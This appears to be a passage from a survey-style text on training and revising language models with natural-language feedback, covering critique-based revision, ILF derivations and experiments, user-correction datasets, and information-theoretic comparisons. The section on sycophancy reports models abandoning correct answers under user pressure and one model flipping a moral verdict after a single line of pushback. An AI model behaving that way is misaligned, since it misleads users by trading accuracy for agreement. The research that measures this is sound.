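Users of chat models don't know the reference solution, and their feedback is often only a few words long. Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) tested whether such feedback helps by comparing revisions made with and without it. They took complaints from 1,000 real conversations and built 2,000 artificial cases, in which Gemini 3 Flash inserted an error into a good answer, for example by deleting a condition from a database command, and wrote complaints about it. Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then revised the answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether each revision had resolved the complaint.

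| Revising model | Cases | Resolved without feedback | Resolved with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Real | 70% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Artificial | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Real | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-8B | Artificial | 49.2% | 80.8% |

Gemini 3 Flash fixed most of the problems without any feedback, so a test without this control would have greatly overstated how much the users' feedback helped. The feedback still helped in every case, and it helped the smaller model more.

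Most of the benefit depended on the complaint's content. In the artificial cases, a complaint that included the fix added 9.3 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 31.6 for Qwen3-8B. Pointing out the problem without giving the fix added about 6 and 17 points, respectively, and stating only that the answer was wrong added about 3 and 10.

The researchers then showed the judge both revisions, without the complaint, and asked which was better. For the real conversations, it preferred Gemini 3 Flash's revision made without feedback 55.4% of the time and the one made with feedback 32.5% of the time. Even when only the revision made with feedback had resolved the complaint, the judge chose it 34% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3-8B. In the artificial cases, these figures were 54.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and about 81% for Qwen3-8B.

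Don-Yehiya and colleagues offer two explanations. Revisions without feedback made more changes to style, which the judge seemed to reward. Models also tend to miss errors when judging that they can't fix when writing. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen3-8B's revisions, it chose the repaired answer 87.7% of the time if it could fix the error without feedback, but only 72.2% of the time if it had needed the feedback. A person's critique is most useful for errors that a model can't detect, but an automatic judge is most likely to undervalue repairs of those errors.

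This could explain why Liu and colleagues found real users' feedback to be a poor signal for improving answers. Their reward model scored revisions written without feedback higher than those written with it.

However, the evidence from real conversations is weaker than the percentages suggest. The researchers labelled some of the revisions by hand to check whether the judge was right about which complaints had been resolved. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

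κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of cases on which two sets of labels agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. It was 0.81 for the artificial cases but only 0.24 for the real ones.

A low kappa can occur with fairly high raw agreement. If both sets of labels said "resolved" 80% of the time, they would agree on 68% of cases by chance, and agreeing on 76% would give a kappa of only 0.25. But a low kappa still means the labels are unreliable for individual conversations. The 34% and 54% figures each depend on two of these labels, because the judge had to decide that one revision had worked and that the other had failed. The artificial cases are better evidence that judges overlook repairs.

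Some of the disagreement probably arises because "resolved" is hard to define. If a user wrote only "That's incorrect", the judge had nothing specific to check. Under the human annotators' strict rules, a revision failed if it made only one of two requested changes, claimed a change it hadn't made, or badly damaged another part of the answer. The annotators said they couldn't be sure they had caught every new error because the answers were so long and varied. Of the three questions, whether a model has fully carried out a critique is therefore the hardest to answer outside artificial tests.

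### Giving up correct answers

A model that follows every critique will also follow mistaken ones. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, and researchers often measure it by telling a model that its correct answer is wrong. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers. When users asserted something false, models reversed 13% to 27.5% of their correct judgments, and OpenAI's o3 did so in 18% of trials.

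Users can sway a model toward a wrong answer without arguing for it. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text. Simply stating the wrong answer swayed them 57.9% of the time on average, more often than appeals to authority (45.1%) or to what other people thought (39.8%).

A model that changes its answer after pushback may be sycophantic, or it may have found a real mistake. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) separated the two with about 760,000 controlled replays of conversations with 11 leading models, including GPT-6 Astra. Each replay contained a question, the model's answer and one line of pushback. The control was the same conversation without the pushback, and it serves the same purpose as a revision without a critique.

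In one example, Sonnet 5 judged that pouring water on an open wound to clean it was acceptable, as it had in all 21 earlier trials. A single line from the user stating the opposite opinion fairly confidently changed the verdict to "wrong".

Moral questions like this one have no answer key, so Huang and Zhang also gave six of the models arithmetic problems. Two Anthropic models reacted in opposite ways. When a user disagreed, Sonnet 4.6 usually redid the calculation. Under most kinds of polite pushback, the share of its replies that showed written working rose from 15% to between 70% and 91%, and about 85% to 94% of those replies ended with the right answer. When the user stated an opposing opinion fairly confidently, Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than correct ones.

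Haiku 4.5 changed correct answers 16.5 percentage points more often than wrong ones. When it showed no working, it changed its answer 98% of the time. Counting only changed answers would make both models look sycophantic, although only Haiku 4.5 was giving in.

### Resisting pressure and accepting evidence

Making a model more stubborn is not a good remedy for sycophancy, because the model may then ignore correct critiques too. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured both sycophancy and resistance to correction in four small open models. If a model's first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked, "Are you sure?" If its first answer was wrong, the model received a note containing evidence for the right one. In a variant, the user presented the same note as a personal opinion.

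| Model | Gave up a correct answer | Corrected a wrong one after a reference note | Corrected a wrong one after the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Both Llama models were more likely to abandon a correct answer when pressured without evidence than to correct a wrong answer when shown evidence. All four models also gave the evidence less weight when it came from the user, the usual source of a critique.

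Training a model to resist pressure often made it worse at accepting evidence. On a fact-checking task, this training lowered the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B gave up correct answers by 32.9 points, but it also lowered the rate at which the model corrected wrong answers by about 50 points. Training the same model to accept evidence on arithmetic problems raised both rates, by 11.7 points for giving up correct answers and 15 points for correcting wrong ones. Training for both goals at once worked better, but it failed to improve both in 7 of 16 combinations of model and task.

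Ma and colleagues found that many of the same internal components drive the two behaviours, which may explain why it is hard to change one without changing the other. However, they studied small models, and Sonnet 4.6's behaviour on arithmetic shows that a larger model can respond differently in the two cases.

### When a corrector should accept a critique

A simple calculation shows how much resistance is useful. Let c be the share of critiques that are correct, u the chance that a correct critique repairs a wrong output, and y the chance that a mistaken critique spoils a correct one. The average gain per critique is

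c · u − (1 − c) · y,

which is positive only if c is greater than y / (u + y). Using the figures for evidence in the user's own words, critiques would have to be right more than 57% of the time to help Llama 3.1 8B, but only more than 30% of the time to help Qwen3 8B. A model that always obeyed, and always succeeded in making the change, would need them to be right more than half the time. A model that ignored every critique would never gain or lose anything.

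When a model is often wrong, most critiques of it may be correct. But people also object to correct outputs, as the SPLASH workers did for 3.6% of the correct queries they saw. If people make this mistake at the same rate for any model and notice every wrong query, the share of critiques that are correct falls as the model improves.

| Out of 1,000 queries | Model that is right 41% of the time | Model that is right 97% of the time |
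|---|---|---|
| Correct critiques | 590 | 30 |
| Mistaken critiques | 15 | 35 |
| Share of critiques that are mistaken | 2% | 54% |

A corrector that followed every critique would fix 590 of the weaker model's queries and break 15. With the stronger model, it would break more queries than it fixed, even though the critics were just as careful. Ignoring every critique would leave the stronger model's 30 wrong queries uncorrected. The corrector can do better than either approach only by working out which critiques are right.

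How a model should evaluate a critique depends on what the critique is about. If a user says that a sum is wrong, the model can calculate it again, as Sonnet 4.6 did. It can also test a critique like "Check your if statement" by running the program. But it can't find out by checking whether the user of the theme-park database wanted names or addresses. The user is the authority on that, so the model should normally accept the correction.

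Many critiques combine a wish with a factual claim. The SPLASH critic who wrote "You should use races table" correctly identified the table needed to answer the question, but another user could name a table that doesn't contain the data. A good corrector would accept that user's goal but look for the data in a different table.

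## Training a model on its repaired outputs

A corrector model can repair a faulty output, but the base model that produced it is unchanged and may repeat the mistake. A feedback memory addresses this by storing the critique and reusing it. Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF) instead fine-tunes the base model on repaired model outputs. People write critiques only during training, and the finished model answers new requests without them.

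### One round of ILF

Chen and colleagues illustrate the method with a short Python function, `sum_every_other`, which should add up every other element of a list, starting with the first. One round works like this:

1. The base model writes `return sum(lst)`. This adds up the whole list, so [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] gives 15 instead of 9, and the program fails its tests.
2. A person writes a critique, explaining that the code "attempts to sum every element instead of every other one" and suggesting that it slice the list in steps of two first.
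3. A corrector model reads the task, the faulty program and the critique, and writes several refinements. One of them is `return sum(lst[::2])`.
4. An ordinary program runs the tests on each refinement and keeps one that passes.
5. The researchers fine-tune the base model to write that refinement when given the original task.
6. They can then collect critiques of the new model's mistakes and start again.

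The training example in step 5 pairs a task with a correct program, as a demonstration would, and omits the faulty program and the critique. The critique affects training only through the refinement, so if the corrector can't apply the critique, the base model learns nothing from it.

Fine-tuning raises the probability of the whole refinement, but it has the most effect on the part that changed. Suppose the base model gives each token of `return sum(lst` a probability of 0.9 and the bracket that opens `[::2]` a probability of 0.05. The loss is about 0.1 on each of the first tokens and 3.0 on the bracket.

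### Why train on the best refinement?

Chen and colleagues justify the procedure by describing an ideal model and working out how to imitate it. Let R(x) be a reward that measures the quality of an output x for a given task. For programs, R is 1 if x passes every test and 0 otherwise. The ideal model gives each output a probability

p*(x) ∝ exp(β R(x)),

where ∝ means "proportional to" and β controls how strongly the model favours better outputs. With β = 2, a program that passes is about 7.4 times as probable as one that fails.

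The aim is to bring the base model's probabilities, p(x), close to p*(x). A common measure of the gap is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p*, p) = Σ p*(x) · log [p*(x) / p(x)],

which is zero only when the two distributions match. Training can change only p, so minimising the divergence comes down to minimising

L = −Σ p*(x) · log p(x).

This is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on outputs sampled from the ideal model. Since nobody has the ideal model, nobody can sample from it.

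A technique called importance sampling gets around this. It samples outputs from some other distribution, q, and weights each one to make up for the difference:

L = −Σ q(x) · [p*(x) / q(x)] · log p(x).

In ILF, q describes the whole process of writing a faulty output x₀, a critique f and a refinement x₁. The probability of a particular refinement is

q(x₁) = Σ p(x₀) · P(f | x₀) · c(x₁ | x₀, f),

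where c is the corrector's probability of writing x₁, and the sum runs over every possible faulty output and critique. The critiques should make good outputs much more common under q than under the base model, so that a few samples are enough. For programs, the process also skips first attempts that pass the tests and discards refinements that fail them.

Nobody can compute q(x₁) either, because it depends on the probability of every critique a person might have written. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that q is about the same for all the sampled refinements. It then cancels out, and refinement i gets the weight

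wᵢ = exp(β Rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β Rⱼ).

Suppose a task has three refinements, with rewards of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. Their weights depend on β:

| β | Reward 0.9 | Reward 0.7 | Reward 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Approaching infinity | 1 | 0 | 0 |

ILF uses the last row, which puts all the weight on the best refinement, x₁*. The loss is then −log p(x₁*), which is the loss for fine-tuning on one refinement per task.

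### How well the approximations hold

Chen and colleagues justify treating q as constant by citing the high quality of human feedback, but q measures how often a refinement appears, not how good it is. Suppose the corrector writes `sum(lst[::2])` in 30% of its refinements and an equally correct loop in 3%. The ideal model would give both programs the same probability, so each copy of the loop should count ten times as much in training as each copy of the slice. Treating q as constant removes this adjustment, and the slice appears in the training data ten times as often as the loop. The base model then learns to imitate a distribution proportional to q(x) · exp(β R(x)), which, among equally good outputs, gives more probability to those the corrector writes more often.

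The refinements weren't equally good either. In the programming experiment, only 19% of the corrector's refinements passed the tests.

A large β makes the assumption less important when rewards differ. At β = 50, a reward gap of 0.2 changes the weights by a factor of about 22,000, which far outweighs a tenfold difference in q. A large β can't help with programs, because every program that passes has the same reward. Chen and colleagues picked one of the passing refinements at random. A very large β also conflicts with their stated goal of producing a diverse set of good outputs, because the ideal model would then write only the highest-scoring summary of each post, unless several tied.

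The error in q may be useful. The ideal model gives a correct program padded with fifty pointless lines the same probability as a short one. Without a limit on length, this is impossible, because infinitely many programs can't all have the same probability. The corrector rarely writes padded programs, so sampling from q keeps the training examples sensible. The derivation explains well why ILF resembles other training methods, but it doesn't show that ILF will work.

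Summaries have no tests, so they require another approximation. In their 2023 paper, Scheurer and colleagues approximated a summary's quality with a language model's estimate of whether the summary incorporated the critique. People preferred the refined summary chosen this way to a random one 56% of the time. Choosing the longest one did better, at 65%, perhaps because 77% of the critiques concerned how well the summary covered the post.

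### ILF as Bayesian inference

Scheurer and colleagues also derive ILF from Bayes' rule, which says how to update a probability in light of evidence. The prior is the base model's current probability of writing summary x for a post. The evidence is a variable I, which equals 1 if the summary is good. The updated probability is

P(x | I = 1) ∝ p(x) · P(I = 1 | x).

This target includes the model's own probability p(x), so an output the model would almost never write stays improbable unless it is much better than the alternatives. That avoids the problem with padded programs.

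The algorithm works by raising a lower bound on the probability that the model's output is good:

log P(I = 1) ≥ Σ q(x) · log [p(x) · P(I = 1 | x) / q(x)].

The method alternates between improving q, by collecting critiques and refinements, and fine-tuning the base model on samples from q. If both steps were exact, no round could make the model worse by this measure.

This reading shows that fine-tuning is the right second step once q is good. It also connects ILF to the common form of RLHF that penalises a model for drifting too far from its starting point. Two of the researchers behind the 2023 paper, working with another researcher, had previously described that form of RLHF as Bayesian inference. The reading doesn't show that critiques produce a good q. Scheurer and colleagues support that informally, arguing that the first output is already reasonable and the feedback is informative.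 The equations don't estimate whether a particular critic is right. If a critique is wrong and the selection step rewards following it, the model will learn the mistake.

### Two summary experiments

Scheurer and colleagues first tested the method in 2022, when they fine-tuned GPT-3 on the 100 selected refinements that InstructGPT had written using the researchers' own critiques. Evaluators compared the fine-tuned model's summaries of 100 new Reddit posts with the posters' own summaries and preferred the model's 51% of the time, counting ties as half a win.

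The 2023 experiment used 5,000 critiques from crowd workers and 698 test posts. The reference summaries were also better, because the crowd workers wrote them for the experiment.

| Method | Win rate in 2022, against Reddit users | Win rate in 2023, against crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT without further training | 35.0% | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on InstructGPT's first summaries | 44.0% | 27.3% |
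| GPT-3 fine-tuned on human summaries | not tested | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on refinements (ILF) | 51.0% | 31.3% |

In both years, InstructGPT generated the faulty summaries, but GPT-3 was fine-tuned because OpenAI did not offer fine-tuning for InstructGPT. The critiques therefore described another model's mistakes, so this part of the evidence doesn't test ILF when a model is trained on its own repaired outputs.

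The 2022 figures have standard errors of about 5 points, so ILF's lead over training on the first summaries is uncertain. When evaluators compared the two directly, they preferred ILF 57% of the time, only 1.4 standard errors above an even split.

In the 2023 results, ILF led fine-tuning on human summaries by 2.4 points, with standard errors of about 1.7 points. In a second evaluation of the same summaries, the lead was 0.6 points (36.0% against 35.4%). The two methods seem to have performed about equally well.

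Even a tie is surprising, because the human summaries were better examples. People preferred them to InstructGPT's first summaries 83.2% of the time, compared with 69.1% for the refinements. Scheurer and colleagues suggest that refinements are easier for a model to imitate. Before training, GPT-3 had an average loss of 1.37 on the refinements and 1.61 on the human summaries, so the refinements were closer to what it would have written.

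### Why the win rate fell

People preferred the crowd workers' summaries to those of Reddit users 72% of the time, so the 2023 models had much better summaries to beat. InstructGPT's win rate fell by 12.5 points between the two experiments, although it received no training in either. The drop from 51.0% to 31.3% therefore doesn't mean that 4,900 more critiques made the model worse.

However, better references explain only part of the change. With 100 critiques, ILF won 19.6% of comparisons in 2023, about 31 points less than with the same number in 2022. It was also behind untrained InstructGPT, after being well ahead of it in 2022.

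Differences in the critiques may explain some of the remaining gap. The 2022 instructions required each critique to include a way to improve the summary, while in 2023, 31 crowd workers described the most important shortcoming however they liked. The earlier selection method, based on how closely a refinement resembled the critique, did no better than chance on this more varied feedback, so the researchers replaced it.

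In 2022 Scheurer and colleagues also judged the final summaries themselves, whereas the 2023 study used independent evaluators. The prompts and training settings changed too. Nobody can say how much each difference affected the results, but the 2023 result is more trustworthy. It suggests that 100 ordinary critiques aren't enough for this task.

### Comparison with a reward model

For each post, the crowd workers also chose the better of two other summaries. Scheurer and colleagues used these choices to train a 13-billion-parameter reward model. It correctly predicted 73.4% of choices on new examples, which is respectable given that the workers agreed with each other only about 70% of the time.

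The researchers then used the reward model for best-of-64 selection, in which a language model writes 64 summaries of a post and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. A separate evaluation compared best-of-64 selection with imitation learning from language feedback (ILF).

| Method, trained on 5,000 examples | Win rate against crowd workers' summaries |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on critiques and refinements together | 26.1% |
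| Fine-tuning on human summaries | 35.4% |
| ILF | 36.0% |
| InstructGPT with best-of-64 selection | 45.1% |
| ILF with best-of-64 selection | 50.8% |

Best-of-64 selection without ILF beat ILF alone by about 9 points. Combining the two added another 6 points and brought the summaries level with the crowd workers' summaries. The reward model and the critiques therefore seem to have contributed different information, although the two best-of-64 systems also used different underlying models.

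The same ILF summaries scored 36.0% here and 31.3% in the earlier table because the evaluators and competing summaries were different. To measure the gain from adding best-of-64 selection, the resulting 50.8% is therefore better compared with 36.0% than with 31.3%.

Best-of-64 selection takes much more computation per summary than ILF, because the model must generate 64 candidates instead of one and the reward model must score each of them. Full RLHF avoids this extra computation by using the reward model during training, but Scheurer and colleagues did not test it. They chose best-of-64 because it often performs about as well as RLHF and is simpler to run.

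The first row of the table comes from an attempt to have the model write its own critique before each refinement. Scheurer and colleagues suspect that learning both tasks was too hard for the model or needed more data.

### Do more rounds help?

The last step of ILF is to repeat the process, and the evidence that this helps is mixed. Scheurer and colleagues trained GPT-3 on 100 refinements, collected critiques of the new model's summaries, and then trained it on 100 refinements of those summaries. People preferred the resulting model 53.2% of the time over one trained on 200 refinements from the first round.

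ILF's advantage disappeared against a stronger baseline that learned from all its first-round refinements at once. ILF won 49.4% of these comparisons after two rounds and 50.9% after three, with standard errors of 1.9 points.

Training a fresh model on the refinements from all three rounds worked better, winning 55.6%. The researchers suspect that training in stages had made the model forget what it had learned earlier. But a fresh model trained on two rounds won only 48.9%, which they could not explain.

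### Teaching a model to program

Programs make a cleaner test because a computer can check them. Chen and colleagues used Mostly Basic Python Problems (MBPP), a set of 974 short exercises with three tests each. Their base model was CodeGen-Mono, an open model with 6.1 billion parameters. It failed to solve 321 of the problems in 30 attempts at each.

Hired annotators picked an incorrect program for each of these problems, preferably one that looked easy to fix. They wrote a critique of it and a minimal repair. The researchers kept 195 examples in which the critique was accurate and the repair passed the tests without changing the program too much.

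Given a critique, the base model repaired a program in only 2% of attempts, so the researchers fine-tuned a copy of it on 44 of the human repairs to act as a corrector. On another 128 problems, the corrector's repairs passed the tests in 19% of attempts, and it produced at least one correct repair for 78 of the problems. The researchers then fine-tuned the original base model on these 78 repairs.

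They measured success with pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If c of n attempts at a problem pass, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. A model that solves a problem in 3 of 30 attempts has a pass@1 of 10% on that problem and a pass@10 of 72%. The final test used 100 other problems.

| Fine-tuning data | pass@1 | pass@10 |
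|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 59% |
| Solutions supplied with MBPP | 22% | 63% |
| Human repairs | 33% | 68% |
| Refinements from human critiques (ILF) | 36% | 68% |

The gain from 26% to 36% is large for 78 examples. ILF's three-point lead over the human repairs is much less convincing because it was measured on only 100 problems, and it disappears when the model gets ten attempts at each problem.

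Training on the supplied solutions lowered pass@1, even though they were correct. Chen and colleagues suggest that these solutions were too unlike the programs CodeGen-Mono normally writes. More of them had very high perplexity, a measure that rises as a model gives a text less probability. As with the summaries, examples close to the model's own writing may have been easier to learn from.

Besides critiques, this experiment relied on 44 complete human repairs to train the corrector and on existing tests for the selection step. Chen and colleagues found that larger models could often act as correctors without extra training, which would remove the need for the repairs but not for the tests.

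### Critiques from a model, and critiques of several bugs

If a model could write the critiques, ILF would need no human feedback. Chen and colleagues tried this with a 2022 version of InstructGPT, which wrote both the critiques and the refinements. Training CodeGen-Mono on the results gave a pass@1 of 19% with one worked example in InstructGPT's prompt and 25% with two, both below the 26% it scored before this training. Using more problems, up to 200, helped a little, but the results never matched those from human critiques.

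*Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023), an earlier report of the same experiment, compares the two kinds of critique in more detail. The researchers read 50 critiques of each kind and measured the length of all of them.

| | Human critiques | InstructGPT critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of bugs addressed | 1.8 | 1.1 |
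| Average length in words | 68.9 | 24.2 |
| No feedback needed | 0% | 14% |
| Unrelated to the program | 0% | 8% |

InstructGPT sometimes wrote "Great job!" although every program was wrong. But its refinements were often correct even when its critiques were not, which means it had fixed those programs without relying on the critiques.

The comparison somewhat favours human feedback, because the researchers had already discarded inaccurate human critiques and gave the rest to a corrector trained for the purpose. The difference between 36% and 25% is therefore not due only to who wrote the feedback. Chen and colleagues expected the gap to narrow as models improved. Model-written feedback helped other models solve problems in Cupiał and colleagues' 2026 experiments, which suggests that the gap has narrowed, but none of the studies described here repeated the ILF comparison with those models.

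The more bugs a human critique addressed, the less often the corrector's refinement passed the tests. Chen and colleagues suggest breaking critiques that address many bugs into steps and having the corrector handle one step at a time.

ILF for programs keeps only refinements that pass the tests, so its training data left out the 50 problems without a correct refinement. If the programs for those problems tended to have more bugs, the base model learned mostly from its simpler mistakes.

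### Learning from real users' corrections

ILF used paid annotators to find faults, whereas Jin and colleagues used corrections that people had written for their own purposes in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Where a user had followed up with feedback, the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite the previous answer using that feedback, then trained Llama with DPO to prefer the rewrite to the original. The training prompts also included a short description of each user's preferences, based on that person's earlier conversations.

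To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, Jin and colleagues kept the users' messages but had Llama write new versions of the answers. The complaints in those messages were therefore about ChatGPT's answers, and some may not have fitted Llama's.

For the control, Llama wrote new answers without seeing either the old answer or the feedback. OpenAI's o3 judged each model's answers against ChatGPT's originals, considering what the user seemed to want. The table also gives results on two standard tests of instruction following.

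| Training | Win rate, user-based test | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% | 21.3 |
| New answers written without feedback | 46.3% | 34.7% | 50.0 |
| Rewrites guided by feedback | 52.0% | 35.2% | 51.2 |
| General reward model, no written feedback | 47.9% | 77.0% | 64.4 |

The control, which used no feedback, achieved about 70% of the improvement on the user-based test and nearly all of it on the standard tests. Users' corrections helped the model most in giving those users what they wanted, and added little to its general performance. As in the summary experiment, a reward model beat written corrections on the standard tests, this time by a wide margin.

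Much of the benefit came from filtering. The researchers discarded rewrites that a reward model scored below the original, along with other poor examples. Training on the rewrites gained more than 20 points on the user-based test with these filters, but only 2.5 without them. The reward-model filter may also discard some good repairs, since Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that automatic judges often prefer revisions written without feedback.

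Two other findings are relevant to ILF. DPO outperformed ordinary fine-tuning on the same rewrites, probably because DPO also learns from the rejected answer. Training on conversations from 1,268 users also worked better than training on a similar amount of data from ten users.

No public dataset contained real users correcting a model's reasoning, so Jin and colleagues simulated users who pointed to the faulty step in 10,000 wrong mathematics solutions but didn't say how to fix it. After Llama was trained on the rewritten solutions, its average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. Two of those tests also covered science and general knowledge, so the improvement was not limited to mathematics.

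Liu and colleagues had less success. They tested whether conversations in which users complained were more useful for training than randomly chosen ones, generating new answers for both. The conversations with complaints gave better results in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a general test of chat models, but not consistently on WildBench, whose requests are more detailed. One explanation they offer is that learning from complaints teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes, which is unhelpful when the user has already said exactly what they want.

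### Training without writing a repair

A complaint can also train a model without anyone writing a repaired answer. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses the complaint to judge each token of the original answer. In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and requests a YES or NO answer. The model writes "YES, water is wet", and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only."

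The method puts the complaint into the prompt, as if the model had known about it in advance, and recalculates the probability of every token in the answer. The score for token yᵢ is

Aᵢ = log [p(yᵢ | request, complaint, earlier tokens) / p(yᵢ | request, earlier tokens)].

If the comma after "YES" had a probability of 0.6 without the complaint and 0.1 with it, the score would be −1.8. Training makes tokens with negative scores less likely and tokens with positive scores more likely, so the model learns to stop after "YES" without needing a corrected answer. ILF, by contrast, only raises the probability of the refinement.

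An irrelevant message barely changes the probabilities. In another example, the user asked for an email and then asked what 27 times 4 was, and the scores for the email were close to zero.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations that a filter had selected for signs of feedback. They also trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, on 14,000 conversations chosen at random.

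| Test | Qwen3-8B | After selected conversations | After random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard v2, difficult prompts | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

When the conversations contain feedback, scores rise modestly on every test. With random conversations, the gains are smaller, and performance on difficult prompts falls slightly. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on the difficult prompts.

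The training data was far from ideal because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on those answers cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, so the improvement did not come from imitating them. The method depends on the model interpreting each complaint correctly, and no test or reward model checks the result. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method cannot separate honest feedback from attempts to make a model misbehave.

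Training a model on its repaired outputs also doesn't settle whether a correction should apply to everyone. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) address this in *Different Feedback, Different Updates* by splitting each feedback message into separate points before training. Let V be the set of answers that fully satisfy the original request, and V_c the subset that also satisfies point c.

| Type of point | Condition | Example | Use in training |
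|---|---|---|---|
| Fix | V_c = V | The essay should have been 2,000 words, as requested | Changes the model's default behaviour |
| Refinement for some cases | V_c is smaller than V but not empty | The pasta should be vegan | Teaches a second component when to suggest a change |
| Neither | No clear, compatible change to the answer | The user also wants a poem | Ignored |

The essay and pasta examples come from the conversations discussed earlier, but they fit the definitions well. Every valid answer to a request for a 2,000-word essay has about 2,000 words, while many good pasta recipes contain cheese.

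Li and colleagues avoid training on complete rewrites because a model asked to correct one fact may also change the structure, detail and style, and fine-tuning would then teach all of these changes. One component of their system trains the model's default behaviour with a version of Kleine Buening and colleagues' method, plus a penalty for departing from the original model. A second component reads each new answer and either leaves it alone or suggests a revision.

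The system, called SLIFT, performed strongly on two benchmarks of learning from feedback. But it uses the base model to sort the points. If that model misclassifies one user's taste as a requirement of the task, training will build the error into the model's answers for everyone.

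## What a critique conveys that a score or a choice does not

The usual argument for critiques is that they can identify what is wrong with an output and how to fix it, while a score or a choice gives only an overall verdict. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares a correct but repetitive answer with a short one full of typing errors. A judge might give both a score of 0.8, and a model trained on the scores would get no information about which answer had which problem.

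### Counting the bits

Information theory measures feedback by how far it narrows down the possibilities. If n possibilities are equally likely and the feedback leaves m of them, it conveys log₂(n/m) bits, so one bit halves the number of possibilities.

Suppose a faulty query needs a single edit, and 40 edits are equally likely to be the right one. A critique that names the edit conveys log₂ 40, or 5.3 bits. A vaguer critique that narrows the 40 edits to four conveys 3.3 bits. A choice between two outputs has two possible answers, so it conveys at most 1 bit. A score out of five could convey up to 2.3 bits, but it conveys nothing about which edit to make if the person would have given the query a 2 whichever edit it needed.

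A choice conveys a full bit only if the two outputs divide the candidates evenly, such as when one changes the columns and the other changes the filter. If the outputs try two of the 40 edits, both are wrong 95% of the time. If the person picks at random whenever both are wrong, a choice conveys 0.05 bits on average.

Critiques also take longer. We assume six minutes for a critique, about what the SPLASH workers needed per example, and one minute for a choice. For the first three rows of the table, we also assume that nobody makes mistakes.

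| Feedback | Bits | Assumed minutes | Bits per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice, at best | 1.0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Critique that names the edit | 5.3 | 6 | 0.89 |
| Critique that leaves four candidates | 3.3 | 6 | 0.55 |
| Choice that is wrong 18% of the time | 0.3 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Critique that is wrong 18% of the time | 3.7 | 6 | 0.61 |
| Accurate critique, with a corrector that finds the right edit 41% of the time | 1.2 | 6 | 0.20 |

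If people made no mistakes, choices would give more information per minute than critiques. Someone making a series of perfectly designed choices would find the right edit in an average of 5.4 minutes, slightly less time than one critique takes.

The lower rows allow for errors. If feedback is wrong with probability e, and every wrong answer is equally likely, a choice conveys 1 − H(e) bits and a critique conveys

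log₂ 40 − H(e) − e · log₂ 39, where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

The 18% error rate comes from the summary experiment in which crowd workers agreed on about 70% of choices. Two people would agree that often if each independently picked the better summary 82% of the time. At this error rate, a choice loses more than two-thirds of its information and a critique loses less than a third, so the critique now gives more information per minute. But the corrector model also has to interpret the critique correctly. NL-EDIT corrected 41% of the SPLASH queries, and a corrector with that accuracy would get only 1.2 bits from a perfect critique.

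The result therefore depends on error rates and times that vary by task. A choice may take longer than the assumed minute, because a person comparing two queries has to understand both. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024) reports a study in which people taught a robot either by describing how its movements should change or by choosing between movements. Learning from language was 11.3% more time-efficient than learning from choices, and its subjective scores were 23.9% higher.

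The count also doesn't account for reuse. A reward model trained on people's choices can score any number of new answers, while a critique in ILF produces one repair.

However, a general comment can settle many comparisons at once. If someone has tried 20 ways of training a model, 10 of which took more than an hour, then saying that anything slower than an hour is useless decides all 100 comparisons between a slow run and a fast one. *LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses this to tune systems such as car designs. A language model predicts from the person's comments which of two results they would prefer. A statistical model then learns from these predicted choices, estimates its own uncertainty, and picks the next designs to test. LILO beat methods that learn from choices or ratings alone, especially when feedback was scarce. The tests used formulas and invented personas to represent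 people's preferences, so they don't show how clearly real people would explain theirs.

### Every kind of feedback as a choice

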